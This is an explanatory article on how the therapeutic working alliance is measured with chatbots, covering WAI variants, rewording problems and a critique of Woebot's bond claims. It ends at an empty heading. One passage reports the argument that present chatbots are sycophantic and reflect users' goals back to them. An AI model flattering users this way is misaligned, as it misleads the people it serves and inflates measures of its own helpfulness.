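# Measuring the working alliance between users and conversational AI over repeated sessions

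## What a working alliance is and why it is measured with chatbots

The working alliance between a helper and the person being helped consists of their agreement on goals, their agreement on tasks and their personal bond. The idea comes from psychotherapy, where it is also called the therapeutic alliance, and researchers there have measured it by questionnaire for more than forty years. Wampold and Flückiger (2023) point out in *The alliance in mental health care* that it also applies outside psychotherapy. Since the early 2000s, researchers have given the same questionnaires, usually slightly reworded, to people who use automated coaches and chatbots.

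Alliance scores are appealing to use with chatbots because they modestly predict how well treatment turns out in human therapy, and a short form takes only a few minutes to fill in. But a chatbot user could give the same high score because the two are working well together towards something the user wants, or just because the chatbot is pleasant and never objects.

### Goals, tasks and bonds

Edward Bordin, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, gave the working alliance its usual definition. In *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, Bordin (1979) took the concept from psychoanalysis and argued that it applies wherever one person seeks change and another offers to help bring it about, including between students and teachers.

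The first part of the alliance is agreement on goals. If an adult pupil wants to play one song at a wedding in June but the teacher is preparing the pupil for a graded exam, they have not agreed on a goal, even if they get on very well. Tasks are the steps taken to reach the goal. For example, the pupil willingly practises the left hand alone for a week because the teacher has explained how it leads to the song. Bordin was convinced that a task helps to the extent that the helper can link it vividly to the person's own sense of the difficulty. Horvath and Marx add that each side must accept responsibility for doing its share. The bond covers liking, trust, respect and the sense that the other person cares, and it lets the pupil play badly in front of the teacher without minding.

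Bordin thought different kinds of work called for different kinds of alliance. A therapist who hands over a form for a daily record of assertive acts builds a different bond from one who shares personal feelings, though neither bond is necessarily stronger. The bond also depends on how long the work is expected to last. Two people who expect to meet three times a week for years will care more about liking each other than two who will part within three months. Bordin's boldest proposal was that the strength of the alliance might affect the result more than the method of therapy does. In 1979 the direct evidence for this was thin, and all of it came from psychoanalytic forms of therapy.

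### From the theory to a score

Adam Horvath turned Bordin's three parts into a questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), in a 1981 thesis at the University of British Columbia. *An exploratory study of the working alliance* describes how he started with a pool of statements from the literature. Experts rated the statements in two rounds to refine and shorten the list. Graduate students in counselling then tried the form in simulated sessions, and clients and therapists later filled it in after their third interview. Horvath and Greenberg published the inventory in 1989, and McGill University's *Working Alliance Inventory (WAI)* page lists it as open access.

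The full WAI has 36 statements, twelve for each part. According to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital that catalogues such instruments, the client rates each statement from 1 (never) to 7 (always), so totals range from 36 to 252. One typical statement is "My therapist and I respect each other"; another is about whether the client and therapist agree on which problems most need attention.

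Hatcher and Gillaspy produced the short revised form, the WAI-SR, in 2006. It has twelve statements, four each for goal, task and bond. *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of it to study online counselling in China. In that version, clients answer from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always), and the score for each part is the average of its four answers. A client who gives 4, 4, 5 and 3 for goal, 2, 3, 2 and 3 for task, and 5, 5, 5 and 4 for bond would score 4.0, 2.5 and 4.75. The overall average would be a fairly high 3.75, which would not show the therapist that the client likes them but doubts the exercises.

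Total scores need careful interpretation because researchers do not all use the same scale. *The working alliance in stuttering treatment* describes a seven-point WAI-SR with a maximum total of 84, compared with 60 for the five-point version. A total of 48 means an average answer of 4 on either scale, but a 4 means "very often" on the five-point version and only "sometimes" on the labels of the original WAI. An older twelve-item form, the WAI-S, also uses seven points. *Working alliance inventory applied to virtual and augmented reality (WAI-VAR)* notes that two of its statements are reverse-scored, so agreeing with them indicates a weaker alliance. *Working Alliance Inventory*, guidance for clinicians from Penn State's Center for Collegiate Mental Health (CCMH), says that no universal cutoff exists and advises looking for changes in scores over time. It also forbids using the scores to evaluate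 staff.

Client and helper each have a version of the form, but with a chatbot only the user fills one in. Clients and human helpers often disagree in their ratings. Li and colleagues compared clients' and professional counsellors' ratings after about 730 text sessions. The correlations were 0.30 for goal, 0.30 for task and 0.22 for bond, which is weak for two people describing the same session.

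Reliability, the consistency of a measure, is one consideration in deciding whether to trust a score. A common index of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, rises towards 1 as people's answers to the statements in a scale become more consistent with each other. *Treatment provision for adults with ADHD during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports alphas for patients of 0.80 for task and 0.76 for bond, which are acceptable. The alpha for goal was 0.66, which is doubtful and means that answers to the four goal statements were not very consistent with each other in that sample.

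Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects what its makers say it measures. One kind of evidence is agreement with another measure of the same thing. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* cites correlations above 0.64 between the WAI-SR and another alliance questionnaire. A second kind is a weak correlation with things the score should not measure. Horvath's thesis already reported mixed results on this. The task scale was fairly independent of how empathic the client found the therapist, but the bond scale overlapped strongly with empathy.

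A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, a user rating a chatbot might read "respect each other" as "it is polite to me". If that user answers the same way every week, the score will be consistent but will be a poor measure of mutual respect. The same problem arises when clients rate human therapists. Watson-Gaze (2017) started from the observation that researchers knew relatively little about how therapy clients understand such statements, and interviewed clients about the ones they had just rated.

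### What the alliance predicts in human therapy

The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018). *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* pooled the results of 295 independent samples, with about 30,000 patients in total, from studies published between 1978 and 2017. The correlation between alliance and outcome in face-to-face therapy was 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299).

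A correlation of 0 means that knowing one score doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that one score can be predicted exactly from the other. Squaring 0.278 gives about 0.08, so differences in alliance account for roughly 8% of the differences in outcome between patients. If patients are split into halves by the strength of their alliance, and both scores follow a bell curve, about 59 in every 100 patients from the stronger half will land in the better half for outcome, compared with 41 in every 100 from the weaker half.

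The correlation also varied considerably around this average. It was about 0.26 for depression, but 0.14 for substance use and 0.15 for eating disorders. Combining ratings from clients, therapists and observers, it was higher for alliance ratings made near the end of treatment (0.30) than for those from the first five sessions (0.22). Flückiger and colleagues attribute this difference to timing, since measures taken close together usually correlate more. The same difference would also appear if patients who already feel better view their therapists more favorably.

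This raises the question of whether the alliance causes improvement. In 66 studies, Flückiger and colleagues compared the plain correlation with one adjusted for factors such as how ill patients were at the start and how much they had improved early on. The adjustment lowered the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22, so those factors do not explain most of it. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) later pooled individual patients' records to examine change within the same patient. According to the summary in *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden*, higher alliance ratings and milder symptoms went together over the first seven sessions, and each influenced the other. For ethical and conceptual reasons, researchers cannot randomly assign patients to a good or bad alliance with a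 therapist, but they can switch a program's warmth on for one group and off for another.

The correlation was almost the same for remote therapy, at 0.275 across 23 samples and 1,178 clients. People who work on chatbots find this encouraging, and it is evidence against the idea that an alliance can form only in person. But the treatments were internet-based courses of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT, which works on habits of thought and action) and therapy by video or telephone, not conversations with a chatbot.

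### Rupture and repair

A good alliance can include ruptures, which *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026) describes as breakdowns in collaboration on tasks or goals, or strains in the emotional bond. In a withdrawal rupture, one party moves away from the other or from the work, for instance by giving short answers and changing the subject. In a confrontation rupture, one party moves against the other, as when a client calls the homework pointless. A repair is anything that gets the two working together again and strengthens the bond.

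Flückiger and colleagues reproduce part of a fifth session that shows a mild strain of this sort. The client, in CBT for anxiety, calls the thought diary "damned silly stuff". The therapist neither drops the diary nor insists on it, but asks whether the diary itself is silly or the thoughts in it are. The client turns out to be afraid that looking honestly at an earlier, wilder self might disrupt a settled family life. Agreement on a task can thus come from negotiation, and here the client's objection was useful because it brought out this fear.

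Ruptures are associated with worse outcomes on average. Babl and colleagues found a correlation of −0.21, though only four publications, covering 301 clients, met their criteria. Results varied within those four. Among 44 young people with borderline personality disorder, more ruptures late in treatment were associated with less improvement in symptoms but more improvement in relationships with others. Two earlier meta-analyses found that repairing ruptures is associated with better outcomes, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.29. *Examining the Roles of Goal, Task, and Bond in Therapeutic Alliance Ruptures*, a study of 221 clients' records at a training clinic, found that disagreement over goals or tasks was more likely than a weakening bond to lead to a rupture. A fall in WAI scores from one session to the next can signal a rupture, but the scores can miss a quiet withdrawal or a quarrel that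 client and therapist resolve before the session ends.

Researchers call the alliance that a user perceives with an app or chatbot the digital therapeutic alliance, and they have adapted the questionnaires to measure it. Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, objects that real agreement on goals requires the possibility of disagreement. Present chatbots tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, so on this view apparent agreement is only the user's own goal reflected back. Brünahl would reserve alliance scales for systems that can challenge a user and repair the strain afterwards, and holds that none yet does. This theoretical argument is strict, since it would rule out the very measurements that could show whether the scores predict anything. The worry behind it is still sound, and Bordin raised a version of it in a footnote on prisons, remarking that staff and inmates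 typically form an alliance too, by agreeing to get through their time together with as little upset as possible.

### Which systems, and why one session is not enough

Several neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with the alliance:

- Rapport is ease and warmth in conversation, which two strangers on a train can have with no goal in common.
- Satisfaction is a verdict on the service, and a client may enjoy every session while doubting that the work leads anywhere.
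- Trust is a willingness to rely on someone, and it forms part of the bond without settling what the work is for.
- Attachment is an emotional tie that shows in seeking closeness and in distress at separation.
- Dependence is continued reliance that a user finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other sources of help.

How far the alliance applies depends on the kind of system. Scripted health coaches hold short, prewritten conversations about a fixed aim such as walking more. *Establishing the computer–patient working alliance in automated health behavior change interventions* (Bickmore, Gruber and Picard, 2005) reports the FitTrack trial of 2002, apparently the first to use the WAI with an agent that people talked to for weeks. Therapy chatbots deliver exercises from treatments such as CBT. General assistants such as ChatGPT were not built for therapy, but people bring their troubles to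 them. Companions such as Replika offer the relationship itself as the product. A WAI statement about agreed goals makes sense to someone whose coach has set a target of 10,000 steps a day, but it is less clear how a companion's user should interpret it.

For all four, a score from one session is a first impression. It still has some value, since Flückiger and colleagues allow that an alliance can form almost instantly, and ratings from the first five sessions of human therapy predict outcome. But a user who has just received an exercise cannot yet say whether it helps, and there has been no time for a problem to arise and be resolved. The statements may also shift in meaning, since "I feel that my therapist appreciates me" is a different claim on the first day than after a painful conversation. With software, the score may also depend on memory. Bickmore's coach needed a stored record of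 earlier talks to greet people properly and refer back to what they had said. A chatbot that keeps no such record cannot do this, even though the user remembers the earlier conversations.

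## Choosing and adapting a questionnaire

A team that wants to compare a user's alliance in weeks one and six needs to settle on a questionnaire before week one, because any later change in wording makes the two scores hard to compare. It is better to decide first what claim the score must support, then choose an instrument that could support it, and only then edit the statements, for example by replacing "therapist" with "the chatbot".

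### Starting from the claim

A company that wants to claim people form as strong an alliance with its chatbot as clients do with therapists must give both groups the same statements. It also needs evidence that the statements work the same way in both groups, a property called measurement invariance. A claim that a new version of the chatbot builds a stronger alliance than the old one is much easier to support, because if both groups of users get the same form, an awkward statement will usually affect both sets of scores in a similar way.

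The level of detail a questionnaire needs also depends on how its scores will be used. To explain why some users improve more than others, researchers need separate scores for goal, task and bond, since one of these might affect improvement while another does not. A clinic that only wants an early warning when someone loses faith in the exercises needs less detail, but its questionnaire must be short enough to fill in every week.

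In a trial of Fido, a Polish chatbot that teaches CBT techniques through Facebook Messenger, the score did not quite match the claim it was meant to test. Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, predicted that users would form a bond with Fido, scoring at least 4 on the WAI-SR. But only four of the twelve WAI-SR statements concern the bond. A user who averages 4.5 for bond and 3 for both goal and task would score 3.5 overall and miss the threshold, while a user who averages 3 for bond and 4.5 for the other two would score exactly 4 and meet it. The WAI also has no universal cutoff, so 4 is not an established threshold for a bond.

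### The main instruments

The simplest choice is the WAI-SR with "therapist" changed to "app", "program" or the chatbot's name. It is short and well studied in human therapy. Henson, Wisniewski and colleagues (2019), in *Digital mental health apps and the therapeutic alliance*, reviewed smartphone programs for serious mental illness. They found five studies that discussed the alliance, but none had tried to quantify the alliance with the app itself. They warned that changing the wording has limits, because what matters in face-to-face therapy may not matter equally online.

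*The Digital Therapeutic Alliance and Human-Computer Interaction* argues more specifically that some parts of the alliance between people may not apply to an app, and that the relationship with an app may have parts that no questionnaire written for human relationships covers. These missing parts are harder to detect, because users will skip statements that don't apply or give odd answers to them, but the data will contain no sign of a part that no statement covers.

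The Working Alliance Inventory for Internet Interventions (WAI-I) adapts the WAI-SR to guided programs, in which people work through online material with some human support. *The Association of Therapeutic Alliance With Long-Term Outcome* describes its twelve statements, which users rate from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Some are about the program's tasks and goals, for example "The goals of the online program are important goals for me". The others are about the bond with the human supporter, for example whether the psychologist who helps with the program appreciates the user. A factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, supported this division. A fully automated chatbot has no human supporter, so a team that uses the WAI-I with one has to replace the supporter in the bond statements with something else, and the original evidence does not cover that change.

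The WAI-TECH-SF, also adapted from the WAI short form, measures the alliance with the online program itself. *Working Alliance Inventory for Online Interventions-Short Form (WAI-TECH-SF)* tested it with 193 patients receiving a blend of online and in-person CBT for depression, and found only one factor. Patients who approved of the program's goals tended to approve of the rest of it too, so separate scores for goal, task and bond would have added little. This result may differ from the WAI-I's because people find it easier to separate the bond from the work when the bond is with a human and the work is with a program.

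Henson and colleagues proposed a shorter form, the Digital Working Alliance Inventory (D-WAI). It has six statements, two each for goal, task and bond. Users answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals range from 6 to 42. Li, Achilles and colleagues (2022) chose it for a trial with teenagers, described in *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial evaluating the effectiveness of a CBT-based smartphone application*. They give "The app encouraged me to accomplish tasks and make progress" as an example of a bond statement. A user could give this statement a 7 because the app sends well-timed reminders, without liking or trusting the app or feeling cared for by it.

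Li and colleagues noted in 2022 that the D-WAI had not yet been rigorously evaluated. Later evidence suggests using only its total score. In *Engagement With Meditation Apps*, Adams, Davies and colleagues (2026) surveyed 536 people who had recently used meditation apps. The total score had good reliability (0.85), but the task score's reliability was only 0.40. The task score combines two statements, and a reliability of 0.40 means the correlation between them is about 0.25, so they hardly form a scale. A team that wants to know whether users accept the exercises needs a longer form.

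The mobile Agnew Relationship Measure (mARM) is based on a different questionnaire designed for human therapy, the Agnew Relationship Measure, which covers bond, partnership, confidence, openness and client initiative. *Assessing therapeutic alliance in the context of mHealth interventions* (Berry, Salter and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team adapted it in three phases during a larger trial of Actissist, an app for people with early psychosis. They first interviewed nine users of mental health services about their alliance with the app. The interviewees talked about a bond with the app and the advantages of getting help on a phone. The team reworded some of the original statements and removed others. This process is slower than replacing a word, but it lets users point out statements that make no sense to them.

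It is still unclear whether careful rewording is enough. *The Role of Digital Therapeutic Alliance in Digital Mental Health*, a master's thesis, used a version of the mARM with 92 app users and found that overall alliance made no difference to how their mental health changed. The thesis suggests that scales derived from therapy may miss what matters in an app. Alternatively, the alliance may have had little effect with these apps, or 92 people may have been too few to detect an effect.

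### A scale written for apps

The MM-DTA scale is based on five dimensions rather than on a questionnaire about human therapists. *Digital therapeutic alliance in the context of unguided mental health apps* (Tong, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) lists them as flexibility, self-initiative, emotional experiences, openness and goals. Openness and initiative also appear in the Agnew measure, and two of the mARM's developers, Katherine Berry and Sandra Bucci, worked on the new scale. The scale has no separate dimension for agreement on tasks, which a third of the WAI's statements cover.

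*Development of a digital therapeutic alliance scale (MM-DTA)* (Tong, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) describes how a 39-statement scale was built in two phases. The researchers first wrote a set of statements and checked their content validity (whether the statements cover the whole concept) and face validity (whether they look sensible to readers). They then tested the scale in a single survey of mindfulness apps with 542 respondents and a 30-day study of a mental health app with 58 people. They checked reliability with Cronbach's alpha and the intraclass correlation, which can show how closely repeated ratings agree.

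The pilot studies also compared the scores with measures of related things (convergent validity) and different things (discriminant validity), and checked whether the scores predicted later results (predictive validity). Tong and colleagues conclude that the scale has good face, content and convergent validity. They do not say the same of its predictive or discriminant validity, so it is too early to use MM-DTA scores to predict benefit, or to assume they measure more than a general liking for the app. Because mindfulness apps consist largely of recorded exercises, the scale also needs testing with systems that hold a conversation.

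| Instrument | Statements and answers | Subscales | Change from the human version | Evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAI-SR, reworded | 12, usually from 1 to 5 | Goal, task, bond | App, program or chatbot replaces "therapist" | Good in human therapy; each rewording needs its own test |
| WAI-I | 12, from 1 (never) to 5 (always) | Task and goal together; bond | Task and goal statements are about the program, bond statements about a human supporter | Factor analysis supports the two parts in guided programs |
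| D-WAI | 6, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | Goal, task, bond | Half the length of the WAI-SR, and about the app | Preliminary; Adams and colleagues found poor reliability for task |
| mARM | A selection from the Agnew measure | Five, as in the Agnew measure | Developers reworded or removed statements | Interviews with users support its content; links to outcome are uncertain |
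| MM-DTA | 39 | Flexibility, self-initiative, emotional experiences, openness, goals | Newly written for apps | Good face, content and convergent validity in pilot studies |

### Are goal, task and bond the right parts?

Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, knew of no standard concept for defining or assessing an alliance with a chatbot. They searched the literature up to December 2024, kept 28 of 1,294 articles and built a framework from them. The framework includes goal agreement, task agreement and bond, along with user engagement and factors that help or hinder treatment. But the reviewers had sorted the studies by goal, task and bond from the start, so their review shows only that findings about chatbots can fit under these headings, not that these headings are the best ones.

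Xu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and Goal-Oriented Factors of Relationship Formation in the Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, looked for the factors underlying users' ratings. Over four weeks, 56 people each tried both Wysa and Youper, two widely used CBT chatbots. The researchers refined the factors in steps, then used regression to see how they related to the relationship with the chatbot. The two main factors were affective support and goal-oriented assistance, and conversational control also contributed. Trust and satisfaction were associated with supportive, effective conversations but did not predict the relationship on their own.

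This two-part structure resembles that of the WAI-I, in which task and goal agreement also form one part and the bond another. Someone typing to a chatbot may not separate "we are aiming at the right thing" from "this exercise will get me there". If so, combining the goal and task scores would lose little information. A team that wants to know whether agreement on goals or on tasks has gone wrong still needs separate scores, and should check that users can distinguish the two kinds of statement.

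The finding on trust is harder to use. Bordin treats trust as part of the bond, so alliance questionnaires include it in the score, whereas Xu and colleagues treat it as a result of good conversations. Their regression cannot show which came first, since a person who trusts a chatbot from the start may also find its replies more supportive. Their set of questions is exploratory, and 56 people is a small sample for deriving factors. The two chatbots were also much alike. Both accepted free text and wrote informally, and neither remembered earlier conversations, so the study could not show whether being remembered is a separate part of the alliance. This would matter a great deal for systems that people use for months.

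The eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory combines conventional subscales with three written for digital settings, according to *Exploring and validating themes of the eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory*. Researchers can use it to test whether the digital subscales measure anything the conventional ones don't, and whether the digital subscales are related to health outcomes.

### What small changes of wording do

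Researchers who use an established questionnaire must still decide whom or what each statement is about. *NoiBene, a Group Intervention for Promoting Mental Health Among University Students* describes a typical adaptation of the WAI-I, which replaces "therapist" with "tutor" and both "session" and "therapy" with "online program". This works when there is a tutor. In *Motive-Oriented, Personalized, Internet-Based Interventions for Depression*, however, the statements referred to a contact person whom the program's text mentioned but participants never had contact with, so their bond scores could only reflect how they imagined this person.

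When a chatbot is part of an app, the questionnaire's statements can refer to either the app or the chatbot. Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026), in *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, studied CanRelax, an app that offers relaxation and mindfulness exercises to adults with cancer. A scripted conversational agent called Lumy coaches users every week. The team used a German version of the WAI-I and wrote "CanRelax app" in the goal and task statements but "Lumy" in the bond statements. This is sensible because users practise with the app's exercises but get encouragement from Lumy.

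However, it makes the total an average of opinions about two things. The 117 users averaged 4.04 for bond, 3.46 for goal and 2.79 for task, for a total of 3.43. Schläpfer and colleagues describe these scores as a good working alliance, although the task score is below the scale's midpoint of 3. If a friendlier Lumy raised the bond score by 0.6, the total would rise by 0.2 even if users thought no better of the exercises. The separate scores matter here because lower distress six weeks later was associated with task and goal agreement rather than with the bond.

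If the questionnaire had named Lumy throughout, a user who values the breathing exercises but finds Lumy tiresome might have rated the tasks lower as well. Using "the app" throughout would have forced users to decide whether an app can appreciate them.

In the FitTrack trial, described in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, Bickmore and Picard gave the full WAI to people who talked daily to Laura, an animated exercise adviser. They changed the substance of the statement "I understand Laura and she understands me" by adding "at least in the best way she can", so that people who know that computers don't really understand things could answer honestly. Without these words, such a person might disagree because of a general view about computers, even if Laura always responded sensibly.

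The added words also make the statement easier to accept. A user who thinks Laura understands nothing can still agree that she understands as well as she can. A high answer is therefore weaker evidence of mutual understanding than the same answer about a human therapist, and comparing the two would make Laura look better than she should. The wording is much less of a problem for the comparison Bickmore and Picard made, between a Laura with social skills and a Laura without them, because both groups read the same words. The bond score was higher for the sociable Laura.

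Karkosz and colleagues considered the goal and task statements less relevant to Fido because it does not set goals or tasks; users decide what to do as they go along. The researchers kept all twelve statements and calculated the overall average, but they also used the bond average alone. The overall average gives two thirds of its weight to the statements they considered less relevant. Keeping these statements is also a problem because a user who picks both the goal and the exercise is likely to report agreement on both, and this would mostly be agreement with their own choices.

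The bond average avoids this, but it can only support a claim about the bond. Karkosz and colleagues could also have rewritten the statements to fit what Fido does. "Fido helped me find an exercise that suits my problem" would still be about the work, and a user who chose the exercise could disagree with the statement. But the new score would no longer be comparable with other WAI-SR scores.

### "Not applicable", translation and who asks

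Some users will find that a statement, such as one about whether the chatbot appreciates them, does not fit a chatbot at all. A scale from "seldom" to "always" gives them no good way to say so, because "seldom" suggests that the chatbot rarely appreciates them and the middle of the scale suggests that it does so fairly regularly. A "not applicable" option lets them distinguish "no" from "this makes no sense". Researchers who study apps already use this option in other questionnaires, including one in the survey by Adams and colleagues.

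A "not applicable" option makes scoring more complicated. Suppose a user gives 4 to all eight goal and task statements, 2 to two bond statements, and marks the other two bond statements as not applicable. The user's average score is 3.6 if the researcher leaves out the "not applicable" responses, and about 3.2 if the researcher counts each one as a 1. Leaving them out can raise the chatbot's score because some statements did not fit it, while counting them as 1 treats a doubt about the question as a complaint about the chatbot. It is best to choose the scoring rule in advance, to give no bond score to a user who answered only one or two of the four bond statements, and to publish how often users chose the option for each statement, which is also evidence about whether the questionnaire suits chatbots.

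Translation can also change a questionnaire. The Fido team had the WAI-SR translated into Polish and back into English, reconciled the differences, and then adapted the phrases to a chatbot. *Self-Criticism in Preventive Guided Self-Help Interventions* reports a similar procedure for an Italian WAI-I. Its alphas were 0.84 for goal and task and 0.82 for bond, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 for the original scale. These values are all good, but they do not show that Italian users read the statements in the same way as Spanish or German users. Back-translation can reveal that a word has shifted in meaning, but even an accurately translated statement can confuse someone who is rating software.

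Henson and colleagues did not settle whether one digital measure could serve everyone or whether differences in region, culture, age and familiarity with technology would require different versions. A simple precaution is to ask a few users in each language to explain in their own words how they understood each statement. Watson-Gaze did this with therapy clients, and Berry and colleagues' interviews served a similar purpose for the mARM.

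It also matters who presents the form. CanRelax users filled it in inside the app, while Fido users answered in separate survey software, mostly at the study site. Answering in the app could raise scores because the form appears in the same place as the agent. Answering at the study site could raise them because the people who built the chatbot are nearby. Bickmore and Picard cite experiments in which people responded socially to computers that gave them social cues, usually without realizing it. If this extends to questionnaires, users may answer more politely when a chatbot asks about itself.

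A chatbot that reads out the statements would also have to reword them. "I feel that Lumy appreciates me" becomes "Do you feel that I appreciate you?", and users may feel rude answering no. A plain form outside the conversation avoids this problem, especially if the team tells users who will see their answers and that the chatbot will not. Teams that must collect ratings in the chat can randomly assign some users to the plain form and compare the scores.

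### A short rule of choice

The MM-DTA is most useful for research into what the relationship with an app consists of. For routine use, the kind of system largely decides the form:

- For a therapy chatbot, use the twelve WAI-SR statements with the chatbot's name in them and report goal, task and bond separately. If a human also supports the users, use the WAI-I and keep the human in the bond statements.
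- For a health coach, follow CanRelax by naming the program in the goal and task statements and the agent in the bond statements, and do not rely on the total. If users must answer every week, the total of the six-statement D-WAI is a reasonable substitute.
- For a general assistant, first ask users to write down what they want help with over the coming weeks, and refer to it in the goal and task statements. Someone who has no continuing aim should get a satisfaction questionnaire instead.
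- For a companion, use the bond statements alone and call the result a bond score, with separate measures of attachment and dependence. Add goal and task statements only for users who have named something they are working on with it.

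## Testing whether a high score means a bond

The boldest claim based on a reworded WAI-SR is that people bond with a chatbot about as strongly as clients bond with human therapists. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) makes this claim about Woebot, a smartphone chatbot that taught CBT in conversations of five to ten minutes a day. All five authors were affiliated with Woebot Health, which made the chatbot.

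### The Woebot study

In two periods between November 2019 and August 2020, 177,212 adults registered with Woebot and were eligible for the study. Three to five days after they registered, Woebot invited them in the chat to answer two screening questions about depression and rate the twelve WAI-SR statements, with "Woebot" in place of "therapist". Darcy and colleagues analysed the 36,070 people, about one in five, who completed both within five days of first using the app. Just over half screened positive for depression.

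The average bond score was 3.84 out of 5. Darcy and colleagues compared this with published averages of 4.0 for individual outpatient CBT and 3.8 for group CBT. They counted any bond score of 3.45 or more as high, using a threshold from a trial of tinnitus treatments. Bond scores hardly varied with depression (a correlation of −0.04), and even users whose answers indicated the most severe depression averaged 3.78.

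The comparison is loose because the human therapy patients answered after two to eight weeks of treatment, while Woebot users answered within five days, and Darcy and colleagues did not test the differences statistically. Their sample is large enough that chance could have shifted the bond average by only about 0.01, but a large sample does not correct for who chose to answer. Someone who disliked Woebot by the second day was unlikely to stay for its questionnaire. If the four in five users missing from the sample would have averaged 3.0, the average for everyone would be 3.17, below the threshold for a high bond. Darcy and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct comparison group and that the app's developers ran the study. The company does not share the data.

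They did publish the average for every statement, so it is possible to see where the result comes from.

| Part | Statement, shortened | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | Woebot and I respect each other | 4.20 |
| Bond | Woebot likes me | 3.89 |
| Bond | Woebot appreciates me | 3.73 |
| Bond | Woebot cares about me even when it disapproves | 3.54 |
| Goal | We are working towards agreed goals | 3.54 |
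| Goal | We agree on what I should work on | 3.45 |
| Goal | We understand which changes would be good for me | 3.12 |
| Goal | We set goals together | 2.88 |
| Task | What we do will help me change as I want | 3.28 |
| Task | We are working on my problem in the right way | 3.23 |
| Task | I have new ways of looking at my problem | 2.93 |
| Task | I am clearer about how I might change | 2.53 |

The four bond statements average 3.84, the goal statements 3.25 and the task statements 2.99, for a total of 3.36. Without the bond statements, the total would be 3.12. The three highest averages are for being respected, liked and appreciated. On the usual WAI-SR labels, 3 means "fairly often" and 4 means "very often", so the average user felt mutual respect with Woebot very often, but felt clearer about how to change only between "sometimes" and "fairly often". Low task scores are unsurprising after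 five days, but they mean that the "human-level" result depends much more on what users said about a program's feelings than on whether they felt they were making progress.

Scores for a later chatbot varied less across the three subscales. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2025), in *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, gave the WAI-SR to 348 users of Clare, a voice chatbot built on large language models, three to five days after their first contact. The averages were 3.82 for bond, 3.74 for task and 3.73 for goal, for a total of 3.76. One of the three authors worked for the company that made Clare. Users needed to have completed only an introductory call of about three to six minutes to be included, so some of these scores may reflect only a few minutes of conversation.

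Schäfer and colleagues call this a strong working alliance and note that it is close to the 3.64 that another team found for Wysa. Yet the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* uses "moderate" for Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot with an average of about 3.6. There is no agreed cutoff for these labels, so they are not very informative.

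### What users take the statements to mean

Before arguing that a score is valid, researchers need evidence that the statements cover the right things and that people understand them as intended. This evidence is weak for the WAI even with human therapists. The editorial *Persistence of measurement problems in psychological research* reports that Paap and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of the WAI from 1989 to 2021 and found that most lacked good evidence on its measurement properties, including its content and factor structure. Evidence that it differs from measures of other things was conflicting. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* takes a more favourable view of the WAI-SR, citing factor analyses that support its three parts.

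A chatbot's bond score is also hard to interpret because the user may be rating a scripted character. All four bond statements attribute an attitude to Woebot, and its script was full of friendly ones. *Waiting for a digital therapist* (Grodniewicz and Hohol, 2023) reproduces a conversation in which Woebot tells a user who feels low that it is there to help and that they can get through this together. A user who then agrees that Woebot cares may believe that the program has feelings, or may only be describing the character, as a reader can truthfully say that Dr Watson admires Sherlock Holmes. Both users would give a 5, and Darcy and colleagues, unlike Watson-Gaze, who interviewed therapy clients, did not ask users what they meant.

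The same conversation raises doubts about the goal statements. At several points the user can continue only by tapping a single reply, such as "Okay" or "I see", which leaves few opportunities to disagree. This may help explain why, in the table above, users rated working towards agreed goals at 3.54 but setting goals together at only 2.88. It would be useful to know whether clients of human therapists show the same gap.

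Many raters answer "not applicable" when a questionnaire lets them. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, trained a language model to conduct a first psychiatric interview by text. Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios, each run once with the trained model and once with the same model before training, without knowing which was which. After each of the 120 encounters, they filled in the WAI-SR, which included "not applicable" as an answer. In 50 encounters (42%), they chose it for all twelve statements.

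Only 21 of the 60 pairs had usable WAI-SR scores for both models. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the missing scores, since the WAI-SR came first and the psychiatrists completed the later questionnaires at high rates. Their written comments suggest that they saw no sense in rating agreement on the tasks and goals of therapy after one diagnostic interview. The average WAI-SR scores were nearly the same, at 2.45 for the trained model and 2.48 for the untrained one. On other questionnaires, the same psychiatrists clearly preferred the trained model, for example rating its empathy at 3.39 against 2.89. With so few pairs, Schmidgall and colleagues rightly treat the alliance comparison as inconclusive.

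Psychiatrists playing a part are unusual raters because they know what an alliance is in therapy and had no problem of their own to work on. An intake interview also has a narrower purpose than a course of CBT exercises. Even so, it is striking that these experts so often refused to rate an alliance after a full interview, when Clare's users could rate one after a short introductory call. Darcy and colleagues do not mention offering a "not applicable" option, so we can't tell how many Woebot users would have chosen it.

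### Why equal averages are not equal bonds

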